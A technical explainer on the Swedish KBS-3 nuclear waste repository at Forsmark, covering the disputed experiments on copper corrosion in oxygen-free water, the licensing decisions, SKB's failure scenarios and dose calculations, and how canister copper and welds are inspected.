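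Freezing is a greater risk before an ice sheet arrives than beneath it, because thick ice insulates the ground. The −4 °C limit applies where the buffer meets the rock. The coldest deposition holes are at the edge of the deposition area, where they receive the least heat from other canisters. The rock at repository depth in Forsmark is now about 11 °C and would have to cool by 15 degrees to reach this limit. SKB chose the depth partly to prevent freezing.

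Once the ice sheet had melted, the extra groundwater pressure, which the canister's 50-megapascal criterion allows for, would be gone. Earthquakes are most likely at that point, because the weight of the ice will have suppressed slip on faults while stress continued to build up. Faults in northern Sweden slipped by several metres around the end of the last glaciation.

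## Experiments that disagreed on copper corrosion without oxygen

SKB counts the oxygen-free groundwater at Forsmark as protection for the canister, but the protection is incomplete if water itself can corrode copper. Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, claimed in 1986 that it can, and he and Peter Szakálos returned to the claim with new experiments in 2007. They dispute SKB's list of processes that remove copper, which for the long oxygen-free period contains little besides corrosion by sulphide, but not its criterion that some copper must remain at every point of the shell.

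Steady, even corrosion would use up the 50-millimetre shell within the million years of the assessment at an average of 50 nanometres a year, or roughly 200 layers of atoms. That is hard to see in an experiment lasting a year or two, so most researchers look for hydrogen instead. If copper takes oxygen from water, hydrogen is left over:

2 Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

Hydrogen that stays near the copper drives the reaction backwards, and corrosion stops once the hydrogen reaches a certain pressure. For the copper oxide in this formula, that pressure is about 10⁻¹³ millibar at 20 °C, according to accepted data. SKB also includes the trace of copper that dissolves and calculates about 10⁻⁶ millibar. By either figure, copper in a sealed vessel of pure water should stop corroding at an insignificant depth.

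### What the Stockholm researchers measured

Hultquist's 1986 measurements used a commercial hydrogen probe, and humidity disturbed its readings. Eriksen (1989) tested Hultquist's claim and concluded that the established thermodynamics held. Szakálos, Hultquist and Wikmark used a better detector for *Corrosion of Copper by Water* (2007). They placed copper foil in a glass of deionised water inside a steel chamber, which a palladium membrane about a tenth of a millimetre thick separated from an empty chamber. Palladium lets hydrogen through and blocks other gases, so any pressure that built up in the empty chamber had to come from hydrogen.

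The copper first used up the oxygen left in the vessel. Hydrogen then appeared, and at 73 °C its pressure levelled off at about 1 millibar, several orders of magnitude above the predicted value. A run without copper, kept warm for about 320 hours, produced no hydrogen. The foil also gained 1.5 milligrams, although the oxygen gas in the vessel could account for only 0.8. The researchers concluded that the rest came from the water. X-ray analysis of the corroded surface matched ordinary copper oxides, with no sign of a known hydroxide, and the researchers proposed that the product was an oxide containing hydrogen.

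In a second set-up, at room temperature, an ion pump continuously removed the hydrogen so that it could not hold back the reaction. After about 7,000 hours, the copper was releasing 0.37 nanograms of hydrogen per square centimetre per hour. If each hydrogen atom corresponds to one corroded copper atom, this is about 230 nanometres of copper a year, which would consume the canister shell in roughly 220,000 years.

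In later experiments the group let the hydrogen accumulate for longer. *Hydrogen gas production during corrosion of copper by water* (Hultquist, Graham and colleagues, 2011) describes a closed test of 13,800 hours at 21 to 55 °C, in which the hydrogen pressure approached 1 millibar. The steady pressure rose with temperature in the same proportion as the concentration of hydroxide ions in pure water. The group took this as a sign that the hydroxide was reacting with the copper.

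Critics suspected that the hydrogen came out of the steel vessel, so Hultquist, Graham and colleagues repeated the measurement in a titanium vessel and reached the same steady pressure (*Corrosion of copper in distilled water without O2*, 2015). This is good evidence against steel as the source, but weaker evidence against the vessel in general, because titanium can also hold a lot of hydrogen.

The group analysed the copper surfaces only after taking them out of the vessel. The regulator, SSM, reported on the tests after they had run for 19,000 hours in *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without molecular oxygen* (2013), and cautioned that contact with air could have altered the corrosion products. This matters because the explanation depends on an unusual product that nobody has isolated.

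### From hydrogen to millimetres of copper

The most alarming figure came from Hultquist, Szakálos and colleagues (2009), in *Water Corrodes Copper*. They estimated that a canister would need more than a metre of copper to last 100,000 years. They drew a straight line on a logarithmic graph through measurements of very different kinds:

- copper released from a gold alloy during 20 hours in water;
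- copper kept in distilled water for about seven weeks;
- a copper rod from a 15-year exposure, with oxygen as deep as about 35 micrometres;
- coins from the warship Wasa, which sank off Stockholm in 1628 and lay in mud for 333 years.

The line is a poor basis for a forecast. The researchers expected the gold alloy to lose copper faster at first than pure copper would. The coins lay in seabed mud, which can contain sulphide, and the researchers multiplied the coins' corrosion by 3.5 to convert it from 5 °C to room temperature. A metre in 100,000 years averages 10 micrometres a year, more than four times the average rate for the 15-year rod. Corrosion would have to speed up over time to reach that depth. The researchers attributed this acceleration to hydrogen entering the metal and a surface layer that protects it poorly.

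By 2015, Hultquist and colleagues estimated corrosion at room temperature at 10 to 100 nanometres a year, a hundred to a thousand times below the average on the 2009 line. At 10 nanometres a year, corrosion would remove 10 millimetres of copper in a million years, while at 100 it would remove the whole shell in half that time.

Their own hydrogen measurements support the lower end of the published range. They recorded about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ moles of hydrogen gas an hour from 140 square centimetres of copper. If two copper atoms corrode for each hydrogen molecule released, that is about 3.5 nanometres of corrosion a year. They argued that the true rate could be at least three times higher, about 11 nanometres a year, because some hydrogen stays in the copper and the palladium. SKB likewise objects that the data do not support that range.

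SKB has also used the 2015 measurements, with the temperatures it expects in the repository over time, to calculate how deeply a canister would corrode. The result was around 1 millimetre in a million years. If this figure leaves out the hydrogen retained in the metals, the researchers' factor of three would raise it to about 3 millimetres. By comparison, SKB allows for a loss of up to 1 millimetre from the oxygen trapped in the clay at closure.

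The KTH researchers hold that the removal of hydrogen controls the corrosion rate, so they could reply that a closed vessel understates the danger. But in a repository the hydrogen has to escape through the clay. At a hydrogen pressure of 1 millibar, water holds about 0.8 micromoles of hydrogen per litre. If the hydrogen diffused through 35 centimetres of clay, with a diffusion coefficient of 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second, and was removed as soon as it reached the rock, the copper would lose only about 0.1 millimetres in a million years.

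If erosion exposed the copper, flowing water could carry hydrogen away faster. In the earlier example of an exposed patch, 0.1 cubic metres of water a year would carry off enough hydrogen to allow about 1.4 nanometres of corrosion a year, compared with 9 nanometres from sulphide. These estimates fail if something consumes hydrogen at the copper surface, keeping its concentration near zero. Microbes could do this, though dense clay suppresses them. SKB used a similar calculation in SR-Site, with a constant hydrogen pressure at the canister, but later judged it less useful for setting a firm upper limit.

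### The missing compound

The thermodynamic objection is that copper could produce hydrogen at the pressure Hultquist and colleagues measured, 0.39 millibar at 21 °C, only by turning into something much more stable than copper(I) oxide. The product would have to be more stable by about 70 kilojoules per mole of hydrogen released, which is far more than ordinary errors in the thermodynamic tables.

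In 2009, Hultquist and colleagues proposed copper hydroxide, CuOH, as the corrosion product. They calculated how strongly a hydroxide group binds to a copper surface and concluded that the binding was strong enough for a solid hydroxide to form. For gold, they calculated that the binding was too weak for corrosion. But strong binding at the surface does not show that a solid would form. A hydroxide group may bind firmly to the outermost copper atoms, which have spare bonds, without any tendency for the metal underneath to turn into hydroxide.

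Later work supports this distinction. According to SKB, reactions at the surface could oxidise at most about half of one atomic layer, and neither calculations nor laboratory searches found a stable compound of copper, oxygen and hydrogen that could keep corrosion going. The searches cannot prove that no such compound exists, but the KTH explanation requires one that forms readily in water and has so far gone undetected.

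Native copper has survived underground in several places, which is why geologists and engineers regarded the metal as stable. Szakálos and colleagues replied that those places might have unusually high hydrogen levels or very little water. A repository could also have both conditions, because dense clay surrounds the copper, so their reply does not clearly count against KBS-3.

### Repeating the experiment

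The first attempt to repeat the 2007 experiment with the same kind of equipment largely succeeded. Becker and Hermansson (2011) did the work at the Swedish company Studsvik Nuclear for SSM and a Finnish research programme, and reported it in *Evolution of hydrogen by copper in ultrapure water without dissolved oxygen*. They ran two tests with copper foil and one with platinum foil of the same area. Hydrogen appeared only in the copper tests.

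Leaking connections had delayed the work and forced the team to cut the programme. The water also contained unexpected amounts of metals, which made the chemistry harder to interpret. SSM nevertheless wrote in the report's foreword that corrosion of the copper was the most obvious explanation. It added that the test did not support firm conclusions about canisters underground.

SKB then paid for two series of experiments with tighter controls. At Uppsala University, chemists repeated the palladium test and, according to SKB, detected no hydrogen that they could attribute to copper corrosion. In similar vessels, they also checked the water and all the relevant surfaces for oxidised copper. After up to 29 months, they found less than a single atomic layer would contain. Producing the amount of hydrogen reported from KTH would have required oxidising tens of layers.

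Searches for oxidised copper provide the strongest evidence in the dispute, because any copper that has corroded must still be in the equipment. Hydrogen is weaker evidence because it can also come from a vessel, a membrane or impurities in the copper.

The second series, at the company Microbial Analytics, used no palladium or steel. Researchers sealed copper and oxygen-free water in glass containers with rubber stoppers and sampled the gas above the water (SKB 2015). They included the grade of copper used at KTH and ran some tests for three years. Only the two-millimetre-thick pieces of SKB's canister copper kept releasing hydrogen above the background level. Those pieces gave off hydrogen even when dry, so it must have been in the metal from the start.

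However, hydrogen already in the copper is unlikely to explain the KTH result. The group reported about 3 × 10⁻⁵ moles of hydrogen from its thin foil over 18,800 hours. The foil would have needed to contain roughly 5 to 10 parts per million of hydrogen to supply that much, but one set of samples of SKB's copper contained about 0.7.

Canadian researchers testing thin copper wires detected no hydrogen at 30 °C, an amount near the detection limit at 50 °C, and an amount equivalent to about 1 nanometre of corrosion a year at 75 °C. In salt water at 75 °C, the preliminary corrosion rate was about 10 nanometres a year and appeared to fall with time. SKB points out that the researchers reported no background measurement and did not check the wires for corrosion products, and that some repeat tests gave inconsistent results.

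The laboratories that found no corrosion worked for SKB, and the one that reproduced the hydrogen worked for the regulator. Someone who distrusts SKB could reasonably discount its summary of the experiments. But other groups can repeat the search for corroded copper, which does not require judging where the hydrogen came from. Nobody has adequately explained why hydrogen appeared at Studsvik with copper but not with platinum in the same vessel.

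### Twenty years in the rock at Äspö

SKB's Long Term Test of Buffer Material (LOT) came closer to repository conditions. In the 1990s the company began lowering packages into granite boreholes at its Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory. Each held an electrically heated copper tube surrounded by bentonite, with small copper plates (coupons) set in the clay. SKB retrieved two of the seven packages, S2 and A3, in 2019 after 20 years. The hottest parts of S2 had been at almost 100 °C, as in the repository, and those of A3 at almost 140 °C.

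SSM commissioned an outside review of how SKB had run the test and analysed the copper. Hicks, Baldwin and Scully (2021), in *Quality Assurance Review of the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company's LOT Experiment*, give the average corrosion depths:

| Copper part | Average depth after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Tube in S2 | 0.2 to 4.8 micrometres |
| Tube in A3 | 0.2 to 13.8 micrometres |
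| Coupons in both packages | 0.7 to 1.3 micrometres |

SKB attributes nearly all of this corrosion to oxygen trapped in the clay at the start, with slight corrosion from sulphide afterwards. Another interpretation is that water filled the gaps early, microbes quickly used up the oxygen, and some oxygen-free process then corroded the hot copper. If corrosion had been steady, the hottest part of A3 would have lost 0.7 micrometres a year, enough to penetrate a canister in about 70,000 years.

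The depth alone is not enough to choose between these readings, because copper corroding at the critical rate of 50 nanometres a year would lose 1 micrometre in 20 years, about as much as the coupons lost. Packages that SKB had retrieved after one and six years are more informative about when the corrosion happened. Their tubes had corroded about as deeply as the 20-year tubes, at similar temperatures, and their coupons had lost 1.5 to 4.8 micrometres, more than the 20-year coupons. If corrosion had been steady, the copper left in the rock longest would have lost the most. Hicks and colleagues concluded that most corrosion probably happened early, and that 0.7 micrometres a year most likely overstates the long-term rate.

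Hicks and colleagues could not rule out that some pitting had occurred. Nobody had examined the copper surfaces before the test began, which makes it difficult to tell corrosion pits from marks left by machining. SKB had also not measured when the oxygen ran out or how many microbes were in the groundwater, and it did not section the hottest parts of the A3 tube for examination under a microscope. Hicks and colleagues found SKB's quality assurance appropriate and saw no evidence in the results that its interpretation was wrong.

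Some critics accused SKB of leaving the packages in the rock to keep the results out of the copper debate. SKB had planned to retrieve them after five years and extended the test as licensing slipped. According to Hicks and colleagues, SKB replied that internal documents from 1999 already mentioned a 20-year test and that its 2016 research programme had announced the retrieval for 2019. The delay lengthened the exposure, but it also meant that the government's expert authority and the environmental court gave their opinions on the application without the 20-year results.

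### The court, the regulator and the licence

In January 2018 SSM and the Land and Environment Court gave the government different advice. SSM recommended a licence. The court accepted the site, the rock, the clay and the environmental impact statement, but wanted more evidence on the canister. SKB's *Two statements on the Spent Fuel Repository* attributes part of the difference to procedure. SSM applied the Nuclear Activities Act, which allows it to approve a project in stages and require a better safety analysis at each stage. The court applied the Environmental Code and had to say yes or no based on the documents it had.

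The two opinions are compatible as judgements of the evidence, since a reviewer can think that SKB will probably be able to settle the remaining questions but has not yet done so. SKB's managing director, Eva Halldén, acknowledged the company had not fully answered the court's questions about the canister. Helene Åhsberg, who managed the licensing project, said SKB had planned to produce the material for the PSAR anyway and would now finish it sooner.

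SKB submitted the supplement in 2019, covering five issues raised by the court, beginning with corrosion in oxygen-free water and pitting. For pitting, SKB assumed that in the holes that receive the most sulphide, sulphide could attack some spots 20 times as deeply as the average. It later described the data behind that factor as very limited. When the government granted the licence in January 2022, it left SSM to judge the copper evidence again at each later stage of SSM's review.

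SKB took a firmer position in the material for the PSAR, concluding that nothing supports oxygen-free corrosion beyond what established thermodynamics predicts. SSM has not yet given its verdict on that material.

### The rate that would matter

The estimates span more than five orders of magnitude. The table converts each to a loss over a million years, assuming a constant rate.

| Basis | Copper lost per year | Loss in a million years |
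|---|---|---|
| Hultquist and colleagues, 2009 extrapolation | about 10,000 nm | more than 10 m |
| Szakálos and colleagues, hydrogen pumped away | about 230 nm | 230 mm |
| Hultquist and colleagues, 2015 estimate | 10 to 100 nm | 10 to 100 mm |
| Even corrosion that uses up the shell | 50 nm | 50 mm |
| Canadian wires, salt water at 75 °C | about 10 nm | 10 mm |
| SKB's conversion of the 2015 hydrogen data | about 1 nm | 1 mm |
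| Uppsala search for oxidised copper | below 0.1 nm | below 0.1 mm |

The Canadian figure for copper loss is too high because the repository will be that hot for only a small part of the million years. The Uppsala figure comes from laboratory experiments in pure water and does not cover salty groundwater or the early warm period.

A corrosion rate well below 50 nanometres a year could still matter. If the deepest attack were five times the average, as on some Bronze Age objects, 10 nanometres a year would be enough to penetrate the shell in a million years. SKB considers such factors too high for deep corrosion, because general corrosion tends to widen pits. Even without pitting, losing 10 millimetres of copper would make canisters exposed by clay erosion fail sooner. With 37 millimetres of copper instead of 47, a sulphide supply about a fifth lower would be enough to cause failure within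 a million years.

To overturn SKB's conclusion, an experiment would have to show a sustained loss of tens of nanometres a year in oxygen-free, sulphide-free water at repository temperatures, or about 10 if pitting were severe. It would also have to account for both the corroded copper and the hydrogen. The 2007 ion-pump test and the upper end of the 2015 range come closest, but neither meets both requirements.

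Sulphide threatens mainly the few canisters with unusually high water flow, whereas corrosion by water itself would thin all 6,000 copper shells at about the same time. The criterion would then fail throughout the repository, and safety would depend on how slowly the fuel dissolved and how well the clay and rock held back radionuclides.

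## What the models show when a criterion is not met

The repository's future can't be observed in advance, so SKB calculates how the repository will change and compares the indicators with their criteria over time. It then assumes that safety functions fail, and examines how that could happen and what the consequences would be.

### The reference evolution

In SR-Site, SKB started from a repository built within its tolerances and assumed that the climate of the last glacial cycle, about 120,000 years long, would repeat eight times in a million years. It calculated temperature, rock stress, groundwater flow, water chemistry and the state of the barriers for successive periods:

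- excavation and operation, when water starts to enter the deposition holes;
- the warm climate after closure, when the clay saturates and the fuel heats it most;
- the rest of the first glacial cycle, with permafrost and ice sheets;
- the later cycles, up to a million years.

SKB reviewed the safety functions for the warm period, and again for the end of the first glacial cycle and the end of the million-year assessment period. It also calculated a variant with global warming, in which the first permafrost arrives only after about 60,000 years. The longer warm period delays freezing and the pressure of an ice sheet, but gives rainwater more time to dilute the groundwater.

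In the reference evolution, the clay stays between −4 °C and 100 °C. The load on the canister peaks at 43.5 megapascals, just under the limit of 45 that applied at the time. The criterion for flow through the buffer does not hold everywhere. On average, 19 of the 6,000 deposition holes lose so much clay within a million years that water flows past the canister, and 0.12 canisters fail through corrosion. The 0.12 is an average over many simulated repositories, and at least 88% of them must lose no canister, since otherwise the average would be higher.

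This is one credible course of events. SKB uses scenarios to explore the possibilities that the clay is less dense, the ice thicker or the groundwater more dilute than it assumed.

### Working backwards from a failed repository

To choose its scenarios, SKB first listed the states that characterise a failed repository, in which one or more safety functions no longer hold. It then searched for every conceivable route to each state, without at first considering how likely the state was. Starting from a lost function gives the search a fixed endpoint, whereas an analyst who starts from events tends to stop at those that come to mind.

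SKB identified five failed states of the buffer: water flows through it, it freezes, its minerals change, it is too dense, or microbes are active in it. SKB analysed flow, freezing and mineral change as separate scenarios, and covered excessive density and microbes within the three canister scenarios of corrosion, pressure and rock shear. It analysed the buffer scenarios first and carried each credible buffer state over to the canister scenarios. It considered the rock at both stages, for example when judging whether the groundwater could become dilute enough to erode the clay.

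When a criterion was met in the reference evolution, the analysts looked for conditions outside that evolution that could violate it. When an indicator had no criterion, or did not meet its criterion, they examined how much worse its value could become.

SKB classed scenarios it could not rule out as "less probable" and included them in the risk calculation. It classed the others as "residual" and left them out, however severe their consequences would be. There is no probability cutoff for residual scenarios, so SKB has to argue that each one is not physically reasonable, given a cautious reading of current knowledge. This judgement can matter more than the precision of any later calculation.

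| Scenario | Reference evolution | Severe case | Class in SR-Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flows through the buffer | 19 of 6,000 holes | All holes, from the start | Less probable |
| Buffer freezes | −4 °C reaches 148 m down | −4 °C reaches 316 m; repository at about 450 m | Residual |
| Buffer minerals change | Below 100 °C | 125 °C for 10,000 years, with no significant effect | Residual |
| Canister corrodes | 0.12 canisters fail | 1.2 canisters fail | Less probable |
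| Pressure crushes the canister | 43.5 megapascals | 49.5 megapascals | Residual |
| Rock shear breaks the canister | Left out as improbable | Upper bound on the likelihood | Less probable |

### The scenarios SKB ruled out

The buffer would freeze only if the rock at a depth of about 450 metres cooled to −4 °C. SKB lowered the reconstructed temperature curve for the last glacial cycle in steps, and −4 °C reached that depth only when the whole curve was about 14 °C colder. SKB estimates that the curve is uncertain by at most 6 °C in either direction. A much colder climate would also tend to protect the repository, because an ice sheet would grow over Forsmark and insulate the ground. SKB also modelled glacial temperatures with no ice sheet, sea, snow or vegetation. Even with unfavourable rock properties, −4 °C reached only 268 metres.

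The analysts also considered freezing and erosion together, because water in an eroded cavity freezes at a higher temperature than the clay does. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, water could freeze at repository depth in later glacial cycles, once the fuel no longer warms the rock. The ice would exert a pressure of at most 26 to 27 megapascals, far less than it takes to crush a canister.

SKB compared published models of how fast montmorillonite turns into illite. According to the model it relied on, converting 30% of the montmorillonite would take more than a million years at a constant 100 °C, and clay altered that much would still meet the swelling pressure criterion. The warmest part of the buffer cools below 60 °C within about 200 years. Another model gave much faster conversion, but its developers had not measured all its constants and later adjusted it to fit natural clays that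 have survived over geological time. Researchers have to measure the reaction at much higher temperatures than the repository will reach, so the models become less certain as the clay cools.

SKB excluded damage from strongly alkaline water by assuming that quality control would keep unsuitable cement out of the repository. That conclusion depends on future workmanship, which laboratory tests cannot verify.

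For pressure, SKB had to deal with a missed criterion. It combined the highest swelling pressure with the thickest ice that geological evidence supports over Forsmark, about 3,400 metres in a glaciation some 140,000 years ago:

15 (clay) + 4.5 (groundwater) + 30 (ice) = 49.5 megapascals

The total pressure on the canister exceeded its design load of 45 megapascals (MPa). SKB cited experiments which suggest that saturated clay does not pass on the full water pressure, but this correction lowered the total only to about 46.7 MPa, still above the design load. Pressure tests on real canisters provided a stronger argument, because the canisters collapsed at around 100 MPa or more. SKB concluded that total collapse should not be expected below 90 MPa, and that only total collapse would release radionuclides.

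The 50-megapascal limit in the PSAR is only just above the load of 49.5 megapascals. The thickest ice in SKB's deliberately extreme simulations, 3,670 metres, would raise the total load to 51.5 megapascals. SKB considers such ice sheets unrealistic because they would have reached the Alps, and geologists have found no trace of any that large.

### From meltwater to a leaking canister

The corrosion scenario begins when dilute water reaches a deposition hole. In SR-Site, SKB assumed that this happens in the 2% of holes with the highest flow, for a quarter of the million years. Clay then washes into the fracture at a rate that depends on the fracture's opening, δ, and the speed of the water, v:

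erosion rate = constant × δ × v^0.41

Doubling the groundwater speed increases the loss of clay by only about a third. SKB assumed that water starts to flow past the canister once 1,200 kilograms of the clay beside it, roughly a tenth, have been lost. From then on, the flowing water carries sulphide directly to the copper.

SKB assumed that the sulphide attacks a band of copper 35 centimetres high, halfway round the canister, with 47 millimetres of metal to penetrate. It also assumed that the sulphide concentration in each hole stays constant for a million years, and drew the value at random from 46 data points. The corrosion formula given earlier then shows why so few canisters fail. Penetrating the copper in a million years would take about 16 litres of water a year at the highest sulphide value, and about 380 litres a year at the average value.

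The highest sulphide concentration is ten times the next highest. Leaving it out halves the average number of canister failures, from 0.12 to 0.06, while adding a value twice as high raises it to 0.21. When SKB gave every deposition hole the average concentration, no canister failed. Sulphide levels probably vary over time in each hole, which would bring the real number of failures closer to zero, but SKB did not think it could justify relying on this.

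The other large uncertainty is how water moves through the rock. SKB used three models of how a fracture's size relates to how easily water flows through it. The semi-correlated model, in which larger fractures tend to carry more water but with a lot of scatter, agrees best with observations at Forsmark. The other two models are extremes, in which size either fully determines the flow capacity or is unrelated to it.

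| Flow model | Holes that lose their clay protection | Canisters that fail | Canisters that fail if no hole ever has that protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-correlated | 19 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Fully correlated | 68 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Uncorrelated | about 280 | 0.65 | 1.2 |

All the figures are averages over a million years. If the clay does not erode at all, which SKB considers possible, no canister fails from corrosion in any of the models.

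The number of failures changes about fivefold with the choice of flow model, but less than doubles even if the clay's protection is lost completely. Better knowledge of the fractures would therefore narrow the estimate more than better knowledge of erosion. The choice of flow model also rests on judgement, because SKB could not rigorously quantify the degree of correlation.

The assumed shape of the corroded area matters almost as much. If the clay cavity stayed as narrow as geometrically possible, the sulphide would attack a band of copper only about 8 centimetres high, and the average number of failures would rise to 0.56. SKB treated this as unrealistic because erosion would have to continue for hundreds of thousands of years, stop abruptly when it had just exposed the copper, and leave the cavity unchanged for a similar time.

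Meltwater could also bring oxygen to the copper if the edge of a melting ice sheet stopped above the repository. To estimate how likely this is, SKB assumed that an ice sheet makes one 1,000-year halt somewhere along a path of about 2,500 kilometres, and that the zone of strong flow near its edge is 2 kilometres wide. There are four advances or retreats per glacial cycle and eight cycles. Only half of the halts would occur over unfrozen ground, where the flow could increase:

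2 ÷ 2,500 × 4 × 8 × ½ ≈ 0.013

During such a halt, the most exposed canister would lose about 6 millimetres of copper if its clay had eroded, and about 0.3 millimetres if the clay was intact. SKB left oxygen out of the corrosion scenario because the event is unlikely and the damage would be limited.

### Why the barriers fail in the same holes

A simple way to estimate the risk would be to multiply the probability that the clay fails by the probability that the copper fails without it. In the semi-correlated model, 19 of the 6,000 holes lose their clay protection. If every hole lacked that protection from the start, 0.18 of the 6,000 canisters would fail on average. Multiplying the two fractions by the number of holes gives:

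6,000 × (19 ÷ 6,000) × (0.18 ÷ 6,000) ≈ 0.0006 canisters

The full calculation in SKB's main report gives 0.12, about 200 times as many. The multiplication is wrong because fast-flowing water both erodes the clay and supplies sulphide to the copper, so the holes that lose their clay are mostly the ones where the copper corrodes fastest.

The dependence also limits the harm from errors in the erosion model. SKB is not certain how clay erodes, but if much more clay erodes than expected, the additional eroded holes mostly have slower water, which corrodes the copper too slowly to penetrate it. When SKB assumed that erosion never stopped, the number of eroded holes rose from 19 to 222, but the average number of failures rose only from 0.12 to 0.16.

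Rock that lets water reach the canister quickly also tends to let radionuclides leave quickly. In the PSAR's central corrosion case, SKB found that the rock reduced the dose only by a factor of about 3, because the canisters most likely to fail lie on flow paths with modest retention. Fast flow through a deposition hole therefore weakens all three barriers: the buffer, the canister and the rock's retardation.

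The clay and the canister also affect each other in other ways. Eroded clay exerts less pressure on the canister, which makes crushing less likely. A canister would sink only long after water had started to flow past it, so SKB did not need a separate scenario for sinking. But once the copper has failed, iron from the insert can touch the clay and may break down its minerals. SKB had no quantitative model of this reaction in 2011 and could not exclude the loss of the entire diffusion barrier. That would affect only retardation, since the canister would already be leaking.

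### Failure by rock shear

A canister can fail by shear while its clay is still in place. This requires an earthquake and a fracture large enough to slip more than 5 centimetres, in a position that the rules for choosing deposition holes failed to exclude. SKB judged shear failure unlikely enough to leave out of the reference evolution, then used a pessimistic estimate of its frequency to set an upper bound for the scenario.

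SKB assumed that shear also damages the retarding properties of both the clay and the rock. The clay is still there, however, unlike in an eroded hole. In the PSAR, SKB found that radionuclides sticking to the buffer reduced the release after a shear failure. It calculated doses for failures between 1,000 and a million years after closure, for earlier failures, and for shear combined with the loss of the buffer.

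The two main failure modes are corrosion and shear. Corrosion failures depend mostly on water flow and sulphide, and take at least about 100,000 years even after water has started to flow past the copper. A shear failure could happen soon after closure, and the estimated risk depends on how often large earthquakes occur and how well geologists can recognise large fractures from inside a tunnel.

### Calculated doses and the changes since SR-Site

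In the PSAR, corrosion and shear are the only two canister failure modes that SKB cannot rule out. SKB's transport report gives a highest mean dose of 0.2 microsieverts a year for the central corrosion case. The Swedish risk limit corresponds to about 14 microsieverts a year, so the annual risk in this case is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one seventieth of the limit. In all the probabilistic cases SKB considered, the mean dose was at most a tenth of the dose at the limit.

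The mean dose includes simulated repositories in which nothing leaks, so people living near one that did leak would receive more. If the PSAR's average number of failures is close to SR-Site's 0.12, the dose from a single failed canister would be around 0.2 ÷ 0.12, or 1.7 microsieverts a year, which is still about an eighth of the dose at the limit.

The rock holds back a larger share of the radionuclides in the variants with larger releases, which narrows the range of calculated doses. Clay colloids could weaken this effect. SKB found that radionuclides attached to colloids could pass through the rock almost unhindered when colloid concentrations were high, but that periods of high concentration would be brief and the releases small. SKB also repeated the dose calculations with simplified formulas and got similar results. The agreement makes a programming error less likely, but it does not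 test the main assumptions, which the formulas share with the full models.

SKB kept large parts of SR-Site's transport report unchanged in the PSAR. It added calculations of how far dilute water penetrates and how fresh water dissolves calcite in the fractures, as well as cases with damaged fuel and fuel residues. These additions did not overturn SR-Site's conclusion, but the PSAR is weak confirmation of it because the two assessments overlap, as they also do in their data on fracture flow.

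The PSAR also contains a new set of hypothetical cases in which canisters fail early. SKB calculated one version with intact clay and one in which the clay gradually disappears. SKB does not expect early failures, but the cases are relevant to the dispute about oxygen-free corrosion, which would affect many canisters at once.

### Removing a barrier outright

SKB also calculated what would happen if barriers were missing from the start, without considering how they could be lost. *A guide to the radionuclide transport calculations in the SR-Site and PSAR* (Lindgren and Marsic, 2025) describes five such cases.

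| Case | Assumed in every hole from the start | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| A | No buffer | The clay's protection of the copper |
| B | A pinhole through the canister | What a slightly damaged canister still holds back |
| C | A large opening in the canister | Retardation by the fuel, clay and rock |
| D | A large opening and no buffer | The clay's share of retardation, by comparison with C |
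| E | A large opening, with fuel and metal that dissolve quickly | The benefit of slow dissolution, by comparison with C |

The corrosion calculations in SR-Site give a good idea of what case A means for containment. If every deposition hole loses the clay's protection against flow, an average of 0.18 to 1.2 canisters fail in a million years, depending on the flow model. Most of the copper survives because the groundwater contains little sulphide and flows slowly past most holes. These figures leave out the clay's other safety functions, so they do not show that the repository could do without it.

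Replacing a pinhole with a large opening tests whether a damaged canister still slows the release, but does not account for the thousands of years in which an undamaged canister releases nothing. SKB examined this delay separately by assuming that one canister, or all of them, collapsed after 10,000 or 100,000 years. Decay alone reduces plutonium-239 to about 75% of its original amount after 10,000 years and about 6% after 100,000.

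None of the five cases removes the rock. Its retardation of radionuclides is the easiest part to subtract, because SKB calculates the release from the canister and clay before calculating transport through the fractures. Without that retardation, the dose in the PSAR's central corrosion case would be about three times higher, at roughly 0.6 microsieverts a year, which is still well below the limit. But the rock contributes more to safety earlier, by keeping water flow and sulphide low around the canisters, and subtracting retardation leaves that protection in place.

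The cases do not measure how likely a barrier is to disappear, and SKB leaves them out of the risk calculation. Apart from the missing barrier, SKB keeps the conditions of the reference evolution. In a real repository, whatever removed the barrier would probably change those conditions as well. For example, clay could erode in all 6,000 holes only if dilute water were moving throughout the repository, and the rock around the canisters would then be a poorer barrier than SKB assumes in the calculation.

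## What can be measured before the repository is closed

SKB's assessment assumes that crews build the repository within its tolerances. Inspectors can check this with scales, gauges and ultrasound, but they can only calculate what happens afterwards. An inspector can confirm before burial that a copper shell is 48 millimetres thick, but the criterion concerns the copper left up to a million years later.

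### Why safety may not depend on monitoring

The barriers have to work passively, so safety after closure must not depend on monitoring, which needs power, replacement sensors, and people who can act on the results. An operator may still monitor the site if the instruments do not harm the barriers and the repository would be just as safe without monitoring.

The evidence for safety must be complete by closure, so SKB's *Design and production of the KBS-3 repository* (2010) requires that crews can both achieve and inspect every property that matters for a barrier's function. Parts that act as barriers belong to safety class B and need more extensive quality assurance than parts in class PB, which only affect a barrier.

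Most checks have to be made before a canister goes into its hole, because retrieving it would expose staff to radiation. For example, three technical design requirements, the properties that must be verified by the time of installation, cover the thickness and soundness of the copper, the density of the buffer, and the flow of water into the hole.

### Copper thickness and weld quality

The copper shell is nominally five centimetres thick, but the exact figure varies between its parts. SKB's *Design, production and initial state of the canister* (2010) subtracts the manufacturing tolerance and the measurement uncertainty from each nominal thickness.

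| Part | Nominal | Tolerance | Measurement uncertainty | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 49.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 48.4 |
| Base | 50.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 48.7 |
| Lid, under an identity mark 1 mm deep | 50.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 48.1 |
| Weld | 48.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 47.5 |

These minimums do not account for flaws inside the metal, which matter most in the welds. SKB joins the parts by friction stir welding, in which a rotating tool softens the copper by friction and stirs the two sides together. The machine records the tool's temperature, speed, force and depth throughout. SKB accepts a weld only if these values stay within set ranges, such as 790 to 910 °C for the tool temperature.

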